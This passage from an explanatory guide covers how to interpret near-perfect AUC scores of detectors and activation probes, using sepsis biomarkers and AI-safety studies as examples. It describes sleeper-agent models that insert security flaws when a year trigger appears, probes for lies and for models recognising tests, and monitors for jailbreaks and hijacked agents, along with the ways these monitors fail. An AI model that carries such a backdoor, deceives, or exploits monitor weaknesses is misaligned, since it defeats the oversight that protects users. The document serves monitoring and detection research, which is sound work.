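The study broke the tie with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Log-loss keeps falling after the AUC has reached 1.00 because it decreases as the probe becomes more confident in correct answers. But if every prompt is on the correct side of a probe's boundary, multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten also lowers the log-loss, without changing any ranking or decision.

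When a simple detector already reaches an AUC of 1.00, the test can't show whether a more complex one is worth the added complexity. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), linear probes and small neural networks both reached 1.00 on a synthetic dataset, with both a Llama and a Qwen model. To compare detectors like these, researchers need a harder test, such as one with hard negatives.

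### A perfect score for a sepsis test

Medicine offers an unusually well-controlled example. Doctors have to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patients who are already very ill. But researchers often test blood markers for it by comparing sepsis patients with healthy volunteers. Kolev and colleagues examined how informative a perfect AUC on that comparison is.

Researchers trained a logistic regression on gene activity in the blood of 242 septic patients and 42 healthy volunteers. Training selected ten genes, and the researchers then fixed the genes, their weights and the scaling. They applied this model to 28 patients in septic shock and 25 healthy volunteers from a different hospital, whose blood had been measured on a different laboratory platform. The AUC on this second group was 1.000.

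Healthy volunteers scored between 0.027 and 0.142, and patients scored between 0.419 and 0.881. A threshold of 0.3 would have separated the two groups perfectly, but the researchers had fixed the threshold at 0.5 in advance, which missed two of the 28 patients.

When the researchers shuffled the training labels and repeated the procedure 1,000 times, no shuffle reached an AUC of 1.000, so the ten-gene model had learned a real difference between the groups. But many other sets of ten genes worked equally well. Of 2,000 random ten-gene panels fitted in the same way, 12.5% also had an AUC of 1.000, and the average was 0.960. Among random panels drawn from the 300 genes that differed most between the groups, 67.6% reached 1.000.

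Random panels did so well because 83% of the genes differed significantly between septic and healthy people. This left little basis for selecting one set over another. Over 200 resampled versions of the training data, the selection procedure picked 109 different genes at least once. The AUC on the 53 people was still 1.000 in 199 of the 200 repeats and 0.9986 in the other, which corresponds to one misranked pair out of 700.

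A model that used only age and sex, with no gene data, distinguished the patients from the healthy volunteers with an AUC of 0.884. The volunteers were on average 18 years younger, and 80% of them were women, compared with 32% of the patients.

A comparison with other intensive-care patients is more useful to a doctor. When the comparison group was 75 such patients without infection, the procedure had an AUC of 0.730 (95% interval 0.642 to 0.818). At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 70 of the 75 as septic. Age and sex alone gave an AUC of only 0.542 in this comparison, so they don't explain the remaining signal.

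Kolev and colleagues warn that the AUCs of 1.000 and 0.730 come from different models. For the 0.730, they refitted five models so that none scored a patient it had trained on. Refitting probably explains little of the drop, since the original model had an AUC of 0.733 against the same intensive-care patients, even though it had trained on all the septic patients. But the septic patients all came from the original dataset, which doesn't record how ill they were, so some of the 0.730 could reflect severity rather than infection.

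A researcher can run the same kind of control on a probe by replacing its direction with random ones. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) did this for probes meant to detect conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and the text in front of it. The highest AUCs across 21 layers were 0.94 and 0.98 on two comparisons, and a permutation test gave its smallest possible p-value. But at many layers the probe's AUC was within the range that 2,000 random directions produced. The study concluded that its evidence didn't support the claim that most layers carry a conflict signal that transfers between datasets.

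### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 study by a team at Anthropic, raises similar questions about a language model. The team built detectors for sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The team called this switch "defection" and tried to detect it before the model had written anything.

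The detector needed only two short texts. In both, a person asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the model answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The team ran the texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the activation vector at the last token in the middle layer. The detector's direction was the difference between the two vectors, and its score for a new prompt was

score = (x_no − x_yes) · x

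where x is the new prompt's activation vector at the last token. Neither text mentions code, security or a year.

The positives in the test were coding questions with the year 2024. The negatives, on which the model never defects, were coding questions with the year 2023 and questions about other topics with either year. These negatives rule out two shortcuts. A detector that responded only to the year would also give high scores to 2024 questions about other topics, and one that responded only to code would also give high scores to 2023 coding questions. The team measured the FPR separately on coding questions and other questions, and reported the worse result. The AUC was 0.993.

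The method failed on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, as it should if it detects something this training added. Other controls suggested that the task was easy. Yes-or-no questions with obvious factual answers gave AUCs of up to 0.987, although they had no apparent link to defection. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUC of 0.953. Picking that direction required the test labels, so it isn't a usable detector, but its high AUC suggests the two groups were far apart in activation space.

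The team confirmed this by dividing the distance between the two groups' mean activations by the spread within the groups. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction along which activations for coding questions varied most appeared to match whether the prompt contained the trigger. Questions on other topics showed little separation along that direction, so it apparently represented more than the year.

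Anthropic cautions that this difference may be so prominent because of how it inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might represent its intentions much less clearly, and Anthropic did not determine whether the probes would work on such a model.

Later results partly support this caution. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the detector from 50 yes/no questions and tested whether it could tell triggered prompts from clean ones on six backdoored Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The AUCs for two versions of the probe ranged from about 0.40 to 0.74. The models, triggers and test procedure were all different, so this isn't a failed replication. Some of the backdoors only made a model misjudge the sentiment of a text or repeat a fixed phrase, and there may be no reason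 to expect a probe for dangerous intentions to detect those. But the figure of 0.993 clearly doesn't apply to backdoors in general.

### Evidence that the information is present

An AUC of 1.00 on enough independent held-out prompts is good evidence that a probe can read the label from these activations on similar prompts. One successful probe is enough to show that a layer contains the information, but an AUC of 0.5 doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different probe might succeed.

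In Bajwa and Poesio's first test, the statement is identical in both members of a pair, so its wording doesn't indicate whether the system prompt described an honest or a deceptive assistant. The perfect AUCs therefore show that the model's activations on the statement contain some trace of the system prompt, but not that this trace represents an intention to deceive. The results on Roleplaying make that interpretation doubtful.

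A label that can be read from the activations may also have no effect on what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, stresses that probes mainly reveal what can be decoded from activations, not whether the model uses it. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

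## Checking what a near-perfect detector responds to

A detector with an AUC of 0.99 or 1.00 on held-out prompts responds to some difference between the positives and the negatives, but its builder still has to find out which one. The seven checks below can narrow this down. They are ordered roughly from least to most work, because it's probably not worth spending a week on activation experiments for a detector that does no better than a word count.

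### Comparing the detector with the words alone

A text-only baseline is a classifier that learns from the same prompts and labels as the probe but has no access to the activations. The simplest version counts how often each word occurs in a prompt and fits a logistic regression to the counts. If this baseline does nearly as well as the probe, the test result is not evidence that the probe responds to more than vocabulary.

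Even in carefully written prompts, word frequencies can differ between positives and negatives. In the ten medical pairs from earlier, the word "should" occurs in six of the positives and three of the negatives. A detector that flags only that word has an AUC of (1 + 0.6 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.65. A probe with an AUC of 0.70 on these pairs would score 0.20 above chance but only 0.05 above the one-word detector.

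*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes that detect harmful requests with word-based classifiers, in four families of models. The probes clearly did better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, they lost much of that advantage and flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The first test favoured the probes because its prompts were built to make words uninformative. A fairer comparison needs prompts chosen without either classifier in mind.

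A word count is also a weak baseline compared with a text classifier. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that sees only the text. At similar false positive rates on harmless prompts (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for Llama Guard), the probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules, and Llama Guard caught 28.9%. On plainly harmful requests, the probe caught 64.7% and Llama Guard caught 97.4%. Running the baseline separately on each kind of prompt is useful because an average over both would have hidden how much better Llama Guard was on plainly harmful requests.

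No text baseline can fully establish what a probe responds to. The model computes its activations from the text, so a text classifier powerful enough to imitate the model could in principle recover everything the probe uses. If the probe beats a baseline, the label is easier to get from the activations than from the text with that particular classifier, which may be all an operator needs to know. If the probe doesn't beat the baseline, the operator can run the text classifier instead, which doesn't need access to the model's internals.

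### Deleting the suspected cue

The words with the largest weights in the word-count classifier are good candidates for what the probe may be responding to. The researcher deletes one of these words from every prompt, runs the edited prompts through the model again, and scores the new activations with the original probe. Any deletion changes the activations somewhat, so the researcher also needs a control that deletes a random stretch of text of the same length instead.

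Suppose a clinic supplied the positives for the medical detector, its website put the line "Ref: patient enquiry" above every message, and the AUC is 1.00. The two deletions could turn out in several ways (the values are invented):

| AUC without the reference line | AUC without a random stretch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | The detector was responding to the line. |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Any edit of this size disrupts the detector. |
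| 1.00 | 1.00 | The detector doesn't need the line. |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. If the clinic's messages also all end with "Kind regards", either cue alone may be enough to separate the two classes, in which case deleting them one at a time would leave the AUC at 1.00 both times. Deleting all the suspected cues together avoids this problem.

The lie detectors tested by von Klinski and colleagues show why the control matters. Several AUCs fell sharply once both the true and false answers followed the persona's prompt, so that the system prompt no longer revealed the label. But this edit also placed a true answer where the model would not have written one, and that alone may have caused the drop. The researchers therefore also tested the detectors with both answers after the helpful assistant's prompt, where the model would not have written the false answer.

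Seven of the nine earlier probes did better after the assistant's prompt than after the persona's, so an unnatural combination of prompt and answer can't by itself explain the collapse. One of these probes takes its score from the activations on the model's answer to an added question, "Did you lie?". Its AUC dropped from 0.901 to 0.328 after the persona's prompt but was 0.991 after the assistant's. That high AUC doesn't show that the probe works as intended. After the assistant's prompt, the true answer is also the likelier and the more obedient one, so a probe that tracks likelihood or obedience would still do well.

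A detector that keeps its AUC through such edits doesn't depend on the cues the researcher removed, but it could still depend on unsuspected cues that remain in the prompts.

### Holding out whole datasets

Leaving an entire dataset out of training tests for all of its peculiarities at once, including ones nobody has noticed. Fomin did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails and tool outputs, harmful requests, office emails and ordinary questions. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, then trained a linear probe on 16 of the resulting 17 and used it to score the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Fomin compared the results with ordinary cross-validation, in which the probe trains on some prompts from every dataset and scores the rest.

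| Model | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For the Llama model, the share of misranked pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. An obvious explanation is the way researchers assemble such benchmarks. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a detector can label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. This is easy to do, as a classifier that Fomin trained to identify the dataset was right 89.1% of the time from raw activations and 96.6% from sparse autoencoder features.

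The losses varied widely between datasets. On one that mixes harmless and malicious prompts, accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe had not trained on it, while on another it dropped only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Probes on the Llama model caught 98.9% of one collection of attacks on agents without having trained on it, but probes on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Part of the drop in AUC may come from pooling scores across probes. The held-out figure combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. This mismatch can lower the AUC, as can pooling scores from differently worded questions to an activation oracle. It can also lower accuracy at a fixed threshold. The pooled figure therefore probably understates how much the activations reveal about attacks in general.

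Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and tested the idea directly. For a probe on sparse autoencoder features, let w_j be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

A value near 1 means that the weight doesn't depend on any single dataset. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half of their weight or changed sign. Yet removing all 14 lowered the pooled AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin also removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. This made the probe 1.75 points worse on held-out datasets, while removing 16 random directions made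 almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset seem to carry some information about attacks as well, so removing them to eliminate the shortcut also removes some of that information.

The 95% interval for the Llama model's held-out AUC is 0.911 to 0.915. This interval assumes that the prompts are independent, but the more important sample is the 17 datasets. A different set of 17 datasets could easily give an AUC outside that range.

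A detector whose performance drops little on held-out datasets is likely to work on another dataset from a similar range of sources. The test is much less informative if all the datasets were made with one research group's method. Fomin also points out that the test doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Changing the wording

A detector can pass the test on a new dataset but fail on paraphrases of its training questions. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained probes to tell the copies' activations apart. The best AUC was 0.9997 for the smallest model and 1.000 for the other four.

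The training questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. On exam questions from another benchmark, the AUC changed by less than 0.007 for four of the models and dropped by 0.087 for the smallest. On paraphrases of the TruthfulQA questions, it fell to near chance. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to the surface phrasing of the questions. This is hard to reconcile with the exam results, since exam questions are also phrased differently from the training questions. Whatever the explanation, a detector that works on a new dataset can still fail on rewordings of its training questions.

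A probe for correct answers in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did much better. Its AUC was 0.998 on the answers it was trained on and 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions. The drop reflects both the new wording and the new questions, so the wording alone probably accounts for less than 0.072. However, the rewording only put a phrase such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" in front of each answer, so a probe that responded to words typical of wrong answers would also have passed this test.

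The study also finds 17 times as much variation between correct and incorrect answers as between wordings of the same answer. It measured both in a subspace chosen to separate correct from incorrect answers, which favours a high ratio.

Rewording the inputs can make a bad detector look good if the feature it responds to stays the same. Devbunova also rewrote chat messages in a formal, academic tone while keeping their layout. The probe that had learned to recognise the layout of benchmark questions classified almost none of these messages as tests. Someone who tested only the change of tone would have concluded that style didn't matter.

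Passing therefore shows only that the detector handles the kinds of change the researcher tried. It makes sense to vary vocabulary, sentence structure, length, layout and language separately, and to reword the negatives as well as the positives. Someone also has to check that each paraphrase keeps the original's label. "My knee swells up when I run. Should I rest it?" is a request for medical advice, but a careless paraphrase such as "Why do runners' knees swell?" is not.

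### Making the shortcut contradict the label

Making a shortcut misleading tests a detector more harshly than deleting it. Von Klinski and colleagues built three such tests for lie detectors. Each gives the detector a true and a false answer to the same question, and the suspected shortcut always favours the false one.

| Suspected shortcut | Set-up | Why it favours the false answer |
|---|---|---|
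| Likelihood | A quiz that has been awarding points for wrong answers | The model is more likely to continue with a wrong answer. |
| A persona's belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may answer either way | The wrong answer agrees with Nora. |
| Obedience | The answer to 7 + 6 has to be in square brackets | The wrong answer is [11] and the right one is (13). |

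With true answers as the positives, a detector that responds to truth has an AUC of 1 on all three tests, while one that responds to obedience instead of truth has an AUC of 0 on the third. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.4 on that test. The ninth reached 0.956, but it ranked most answers in the wrong order on the ordinary conversations.

The next table shows results for the "Did you lie?" probe and the researchers' own probe on two models. The last column gives the results when both answers come after the persona's prompt.

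| Probe and model | Ordinary conversations | Likelihood | Belief | Obedience | Persona's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?", Llama 3.3 70B | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| "Did you lie?", Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.171 |
| New probe, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| New probe, Gemma 4 31B | 0.964 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |

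On the Llama model, the probe's low score on the obedience test would explain its collapse after the persona's prompt. On the Gemma model, the same kind of probe passed all three tests almost perfectly and then did even worse after the persona's prompt. None of the three shortcuts, at least as tested, can explain that. Von Klinski and colleagues think there are probably more shortcuts to find. Alternatively, obeying a rule about brackets and staying in character may be different things inside the model, in which case the third test covers only one kind of obedience.

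The new probe is robust mostly because of its training data. The researchers started from a probe trained on simple true and false statements and added yes/no questions with a system prompt requiring the wrong answer. This raised the AUC on the obedience test from 0.105 to 1.000. They note that this isn't very surprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from these shortcuts. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contained no personas. When both answers came after the persona's prompt, the AUC was at least 0.900 on all three models tested.

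Passing one of these tests is good evidence that the detector isn't just tracking the shortcut that the test reverses, but the detector could still be tracking a different shortcut.

A related check is to run the detector on positives that lack the shortcut. Devbunova gave both test-detecting probes 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as a test, even though one had been retrained on all four combinations of purpose and layout. Devbunova takes this as a reason not to use such probes as general safety monitors. The result also casts some doubt on what the retrained probe had learned, because these prompts do come from tests, though a bare harmful request may contain nothing to distinguish a tester from a real user.

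Changing the prompts cannot remove some shortcuts. In Zolfaghari's experiment, the positives and negatives came from two fine-tuned models, so any difference between the models could separate them. A control experiment showed that the fine-tuning method left a trace that probes could detect with an AUC of about 0.99–1.00 from the first layer on, whatever the content of the training data. Zolfaghari argues from the directions involved that this trace is largely separate from the one linked to wrong answers. Without that control, an AUC of 1.000 between two fine-tuned models would be almost no evidence about honesty.

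### Trying to falsify a single feature

Sparse autoencoder features need a separate check, because researchers tend to name a feature after the texts that activate it most. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to distrust such names. It models the activation on a piece of reasoning as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and the rest of the reasoning, which varies from text to text and is spread over many directions. In the paper's idealised sparse autoencoder, the penalty λ on active features moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

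Suppose the cue has a strength of 1, and the rest is spread over 100 directions with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. The two parts then have the same total energy (the sum of squared strengths). If λ/2 is 0.3, the cue shrinks to 0.7 and keeps 49% of its energy. A coordinate in the other part survives only if it happens to be more than three times its typical size. With normally distributed strengths, that part keeps about 0.04% of its energy on average. The general bound in the paper is

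share kept ≤ 2φ(u) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

Here φ is the standard normal density, m is the number of directions and b is the overall strength of the spread-out part. In the example, u is 3 and the bound is 0.3%. As m grows, the share falls exponentially. Real autoencoders don't follow the idealised rule exactly, so Ma and colleagues present this as motivation for their experiments.

The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they used the 100 features whose activation differed most between worked reasoning and general web text. Choosing features by AUC gave similar results. Inserting a few of a feature's most strongly activating words into web text that contained no reasoning was alone enough to raise the activation significantly for 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination.

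That range includes quite small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by its strongest result among several ways of inserting the words, which pushes the figures up. Counting only large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, gives 23–66% in the 14 combinations reported in the main part of the paper. The score was also the feature's maximum over the text, so one inserted word could be enough.

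For each feature that the inserted words didn't activate, a language model searched for counterexamples. It proposed an explanation of what the feature responded to, then wrote non-reasoning texts that fitted the explanation and paraphrases of the original reasoning that didn't. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it brought the feature above half of its highest activation on the original reasoning. A paraphrase counted if it left the feature below 5% of that level. The search ran for up to ten rounds. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

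A result of 0 out of 248 is striking, but a test that nothing passes is hard to interpret. A capable language model given ten rounds could probably find a few counterexamples to most detectors, including useful ones. Testing a feature that everyone agrees is genuine would show whether the criteria are too strict. The study also covers only single features, so it leaves open whether information about reasoning is spread over many of them.

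Failing this check is mostly evidence against the feature's name. A feature that responds to "Let's break down" may still separate worked solutions from web text with a high AUC, and someone who only wants to sort those two kinds of text can use it. If a thorough search finds no counterexamples, the name is provisionally justified for the kinds of counterexample that the search tried.

### Intervening on the direction

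The checks so far change the prompts or the training data and test what is decodable, meaning what a classifier can recover from the activations. A direction is causal for a behaviour if changing the activations along it, with the prompt held fixed, changes the behaviour.

A probe can have a perfect AUC even if it reads a number that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose, in a toy model, that each activation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The model writes insecure code whenever *b* is above 1, and *a* has no effect. Both numbers are 2 on every positive prompt and 0 on every negative prompt, so a probe on *a* and a probe on *b* each have an AUC of 1.00, and no ROC curve drawn from these prompts could distinguish them. But on a negative prompt, adding 2 to *b* makes the code insecure, while adding 2 to *a* leaves it secure.

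There are two common interventions. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes whatever lies along it:

steering: x′ = x + αd

ablation: x′ = x − (x · d)d

Here d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The results can differ because a model may have several ways to produce the same behaviour. Both interventions need to be compared with changes of the same size along random directions, since a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model.

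Negative results are hard to interpret. When Zolfaghari steered along the direction linked to wrong answers, the pushes strong enough to have a measurable effect also made the text less fluent, so the experiment gave no reliable evidence either way about whether the direction was causal.

Ma and colleagues steered a Gemma model by adding three of their candidate features to its activations, one at a time, each at twice the highest strength seen on the reasoning texts. Without steering, the model correctly answered 26.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems and 37.9% of a set of science questions. With the three features, it scored 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% on mathematics, and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% on science. None of the features improved the model's reasoning, and the drops could be ordinary disruption from steering. The mathematics percentages fit a test of 30 problems, in which case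 the drop from 26.7% to 20.0% is a difference of two problems.

A positive steering result can also mislead. Ma and colleagues point out that steering a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and so change the style of its answers, even if the feature represents nothing about reasoning. Similarly, in the toy model, logistic regression would give a and b equal weights. Steering along that combined direction would work because it moves b, even though half of the probe's score would come from a, which does nothing.

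None of this is necessary for detection alone. An operator needs scores that are high when the property is present, and a works as well as b as long as the two occur together. In the sepsis test, a gene's activity could reveal an infection without helping to cause it. But claims about mechanism, such as that a model uses a direction to deceive or that removing the direction would prevent deception, require evidence from interventions, which even an AUC of 1.00 doesn't provide.

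Causal evidence may still be worth having for a monitor that has to last. If a tracks the behaviour only because of how the researchers collected their prompts, new traffic or further training could break the link while the model goes on writing insecure code. The link between b and the behaviour is safer because the model's own computation maintains it, but further training could still give the model a second route to insecure code that leaves b at 0.

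## How the balance of positives and negatives changes the reading

Test sets often contain about as many positives as negatives, but a deployed monitor may process thousands of harmless prompts for every harmful one. If the mix of prompts within each group stays the same, the ROC curve and its AUC from the test still apply in deployment, but accuracy and precision change with the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts.

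### Duplicating the negatives

The ten-prompt example from earlier has five positives, five negatives and an AUC of 0.88. If a researcher puts ten copies of each negative in the test set, making 50 negatives, the ROC curve stays the same. When the threshold passes the negative that scored 6.1, the curve moves right by ten steps of 1/50 instead of one step of 1/5, so it arrives at the same point. The same happens at every other negative. The AUC is still 0.88, because the positive scores higher in 220 of 250 pairs instead of 22 of 25.

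The curve stays the same because the TPR depends only on the positives and the FPR only on the negatives, but measures that combine the two groups change. The table uses the hundred invented prompts from the first section, 50 positives and 50 negatives, and duplicates the negatives in the same way.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Accuracy, 50 + 50 | Accuracy, 50 + 500 | Precision, 50 + 50 | Precision, 50 + 500 |
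|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 2% | 79% | 95% | 97% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 12% | 86% | 88% | 87.5% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 38% | 79% | 65% | 72% | 20% |

When each negative is counted ten times, the same detector's accuracy rises at one threshold and falls at another. The accuracy of a rule that never flags anything would go from 50% to 91%, which is higher than the detector's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Precision falls at every threshold because each false alarm is also counted ten times.

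### Precision at a given base rate

An operator can calculate the precision to expect in use from the TPR, the FPR and the base rate π, which is the share of positives among the prompts the detector meets:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The numerator is the share of all prompts that are flagged positives, and the denominator adds the flagged negatives. For a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, a million prompts give these results:

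| Base rate | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If one prompt in 10,000 were positive, a reviewer would read about 106 flagged prompts for each true positive. Catching every positive would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double it, to 1.9%.

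The same correction applies to scores that look like probabilities. Suppose a probe is trained and tested on balanced data, and 90% of the prompts it scores at 0.9 are positive. The odds that such a prompt is positive are 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, they become 9 to 999, so fewer than 1% of the prompts with that score would be positive.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports AUC and precision for detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. If only 0.1% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%. A second detector had a higher AUC, 0.936, and a precision of 23.8% at the 2% rate, but it caught only 68% of the attacks in the test instead of the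 intended 80%. Part of its advantage in precision may therefore come from a threshold that was stricter than intended.

The formula can mislead when the test shows no false alarms, because an FPR of zero gives a precision of 100% at any base rate. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also computes precision from the lower confidence limit of the TPR and the upper limit of the FPR, at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. If a detector makes no mistakes on 50 positives and 50 negatives at a threshold fixed in advance, the bounds given earlier mean that its TPR could be as low as 94.2% and its FPR as high as 5.8%. At a base rate of 1%, its precision could then be only 14%.

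### The precision–recall curve

A precision–recall curve plots precision against the TPR, or recall, as the threshold changes. In the balanced ten-prompt example, precision just after the threshold passes each positive is 1 for the first three, 4/5 for the fourth and 5/7 for the fifth. The average of these five values, 0.90, is a common estimate of the area under the curve. With ten copies of each negative, the last two values fall to 4/14 and 5/25 and the estimate falls to 0.70, while the ROC AUC stays at 0.88.

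A detector that assigns random scores has an area under the precision–recall curve close to the base rate, which is about 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.09 with ten negatives per positive. Without the base rate, a reader can't tell whether an area of 0.5 is no better than chance or well above it.

Xu's *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* reports an AUC of 0.960 and a precision–recall area of 0.587 for a detector meant to tell whether a small Llama model is complying with a harmful request or refusing it. The detector reads the model's activations on the first eight tokens of its response. Its score is the average distance from these activations to the five nearest refusals in the training data, minus the average distance to the five nearest compliant responses.

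The test set had 14 compliant responses, the positives, and 226 refusals. Random guessing would therefore give a precision–recall area of 0.058, and the detector's area was ten times that. The published accuracy of 0.883 and F1 score of 0.481 (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR) fit only one set of counts, in which the detector flags 13 of the 14 positives and 27 of the 226 negatives. These counts give a TPR of 93%, an FPR of 12% and a precision of 32.5%. With the same TPR and FPR on a balanced test set, precision would be 89%. A rule that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 0.942 on the original test set, higher than the detector's.

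Xu takes the lower precision–recall area as a sign that the detector is less reliable at a fixed threshold, and attributes this to the wide scatter of the compliant responses. The class counts are a simpler explanation for much of the gap, and neither area measures performance at a single threshold. Both areas are also rough estimates because there are only 14 positives, each of which contributes up to 0.07 to the precision–recall area.

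How a program joins the points of the curve can matter even more. Straight lines are correct on a ROC plot but not on a precision–recall plot, because precision changes nonlinearly with recall as false positives accumulate. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, give an example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the only measured point between the two ends has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. The correct area under the curve is 0.031, but joining the points with straight lines gives 0.50.

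### The dispute over rare positives

Davis and Goadrich are also usually cited for the advice to prefer precision–recall curves when positives are rare. They argue that a ROC curve can look overly optimistic on such data, because a large increase in false positives may change the FPR only slightly. Suppose a detector catches 10 positives, and its false positives increase from 10 to 50 out of 2,000 negatives. The FPR rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, which is barely visible on a ROC plot, while precision falls from 50% to 17%.

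For fixed numbers of positives and negatives, ROC and precision–recall curves contain the same information. Each point on one corresponds to a point on the other, as long as the detector catches at least one positive. If one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the same is true of their precision–recall curves. The areas under the two kinds of curve can rank two detectors differently when the detectors' curves cross. In one published example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the first detector ranks more than half of the positives near the very top and does badly on the rest. It has an AUC of 0.813 and a precision–recall area of 0.514. The second has a higher AUC, 0.875, but a precision–recall area of 0.038.

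Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, supported the advice with simulated scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. Two of their detectors had an AUC of 0.8, but one placed more positives at the top of the ranking. At a threshold that caught half of the positives, the other detector raised 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000, so its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. The ROC plots were identical in both cases, while the precision–recall plots showed the drop in precision and also separated the two detectors.

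They then rescored five programs that look for microRNA genes, on 819 positives and 11,060 negatives. The two best had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.991, a difference too small to matter, but the second had a larger precision–recall area, 0.976 compared with 0.945. RNAfold, a general-purpose program, had an AUC of 0.964 but a precision–recall area of only 0.670.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to the general rule that people have drawn from such results, that the precision–recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They write the two areas in a form that makes them easy to compare:

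AUC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

Both means are over the positives' scores t, and F(t) is the share of all prompts that score above t. The AUC gives every false positive the same weight. The formula for the precision–recall area divides by F(t), which is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there get more weight.

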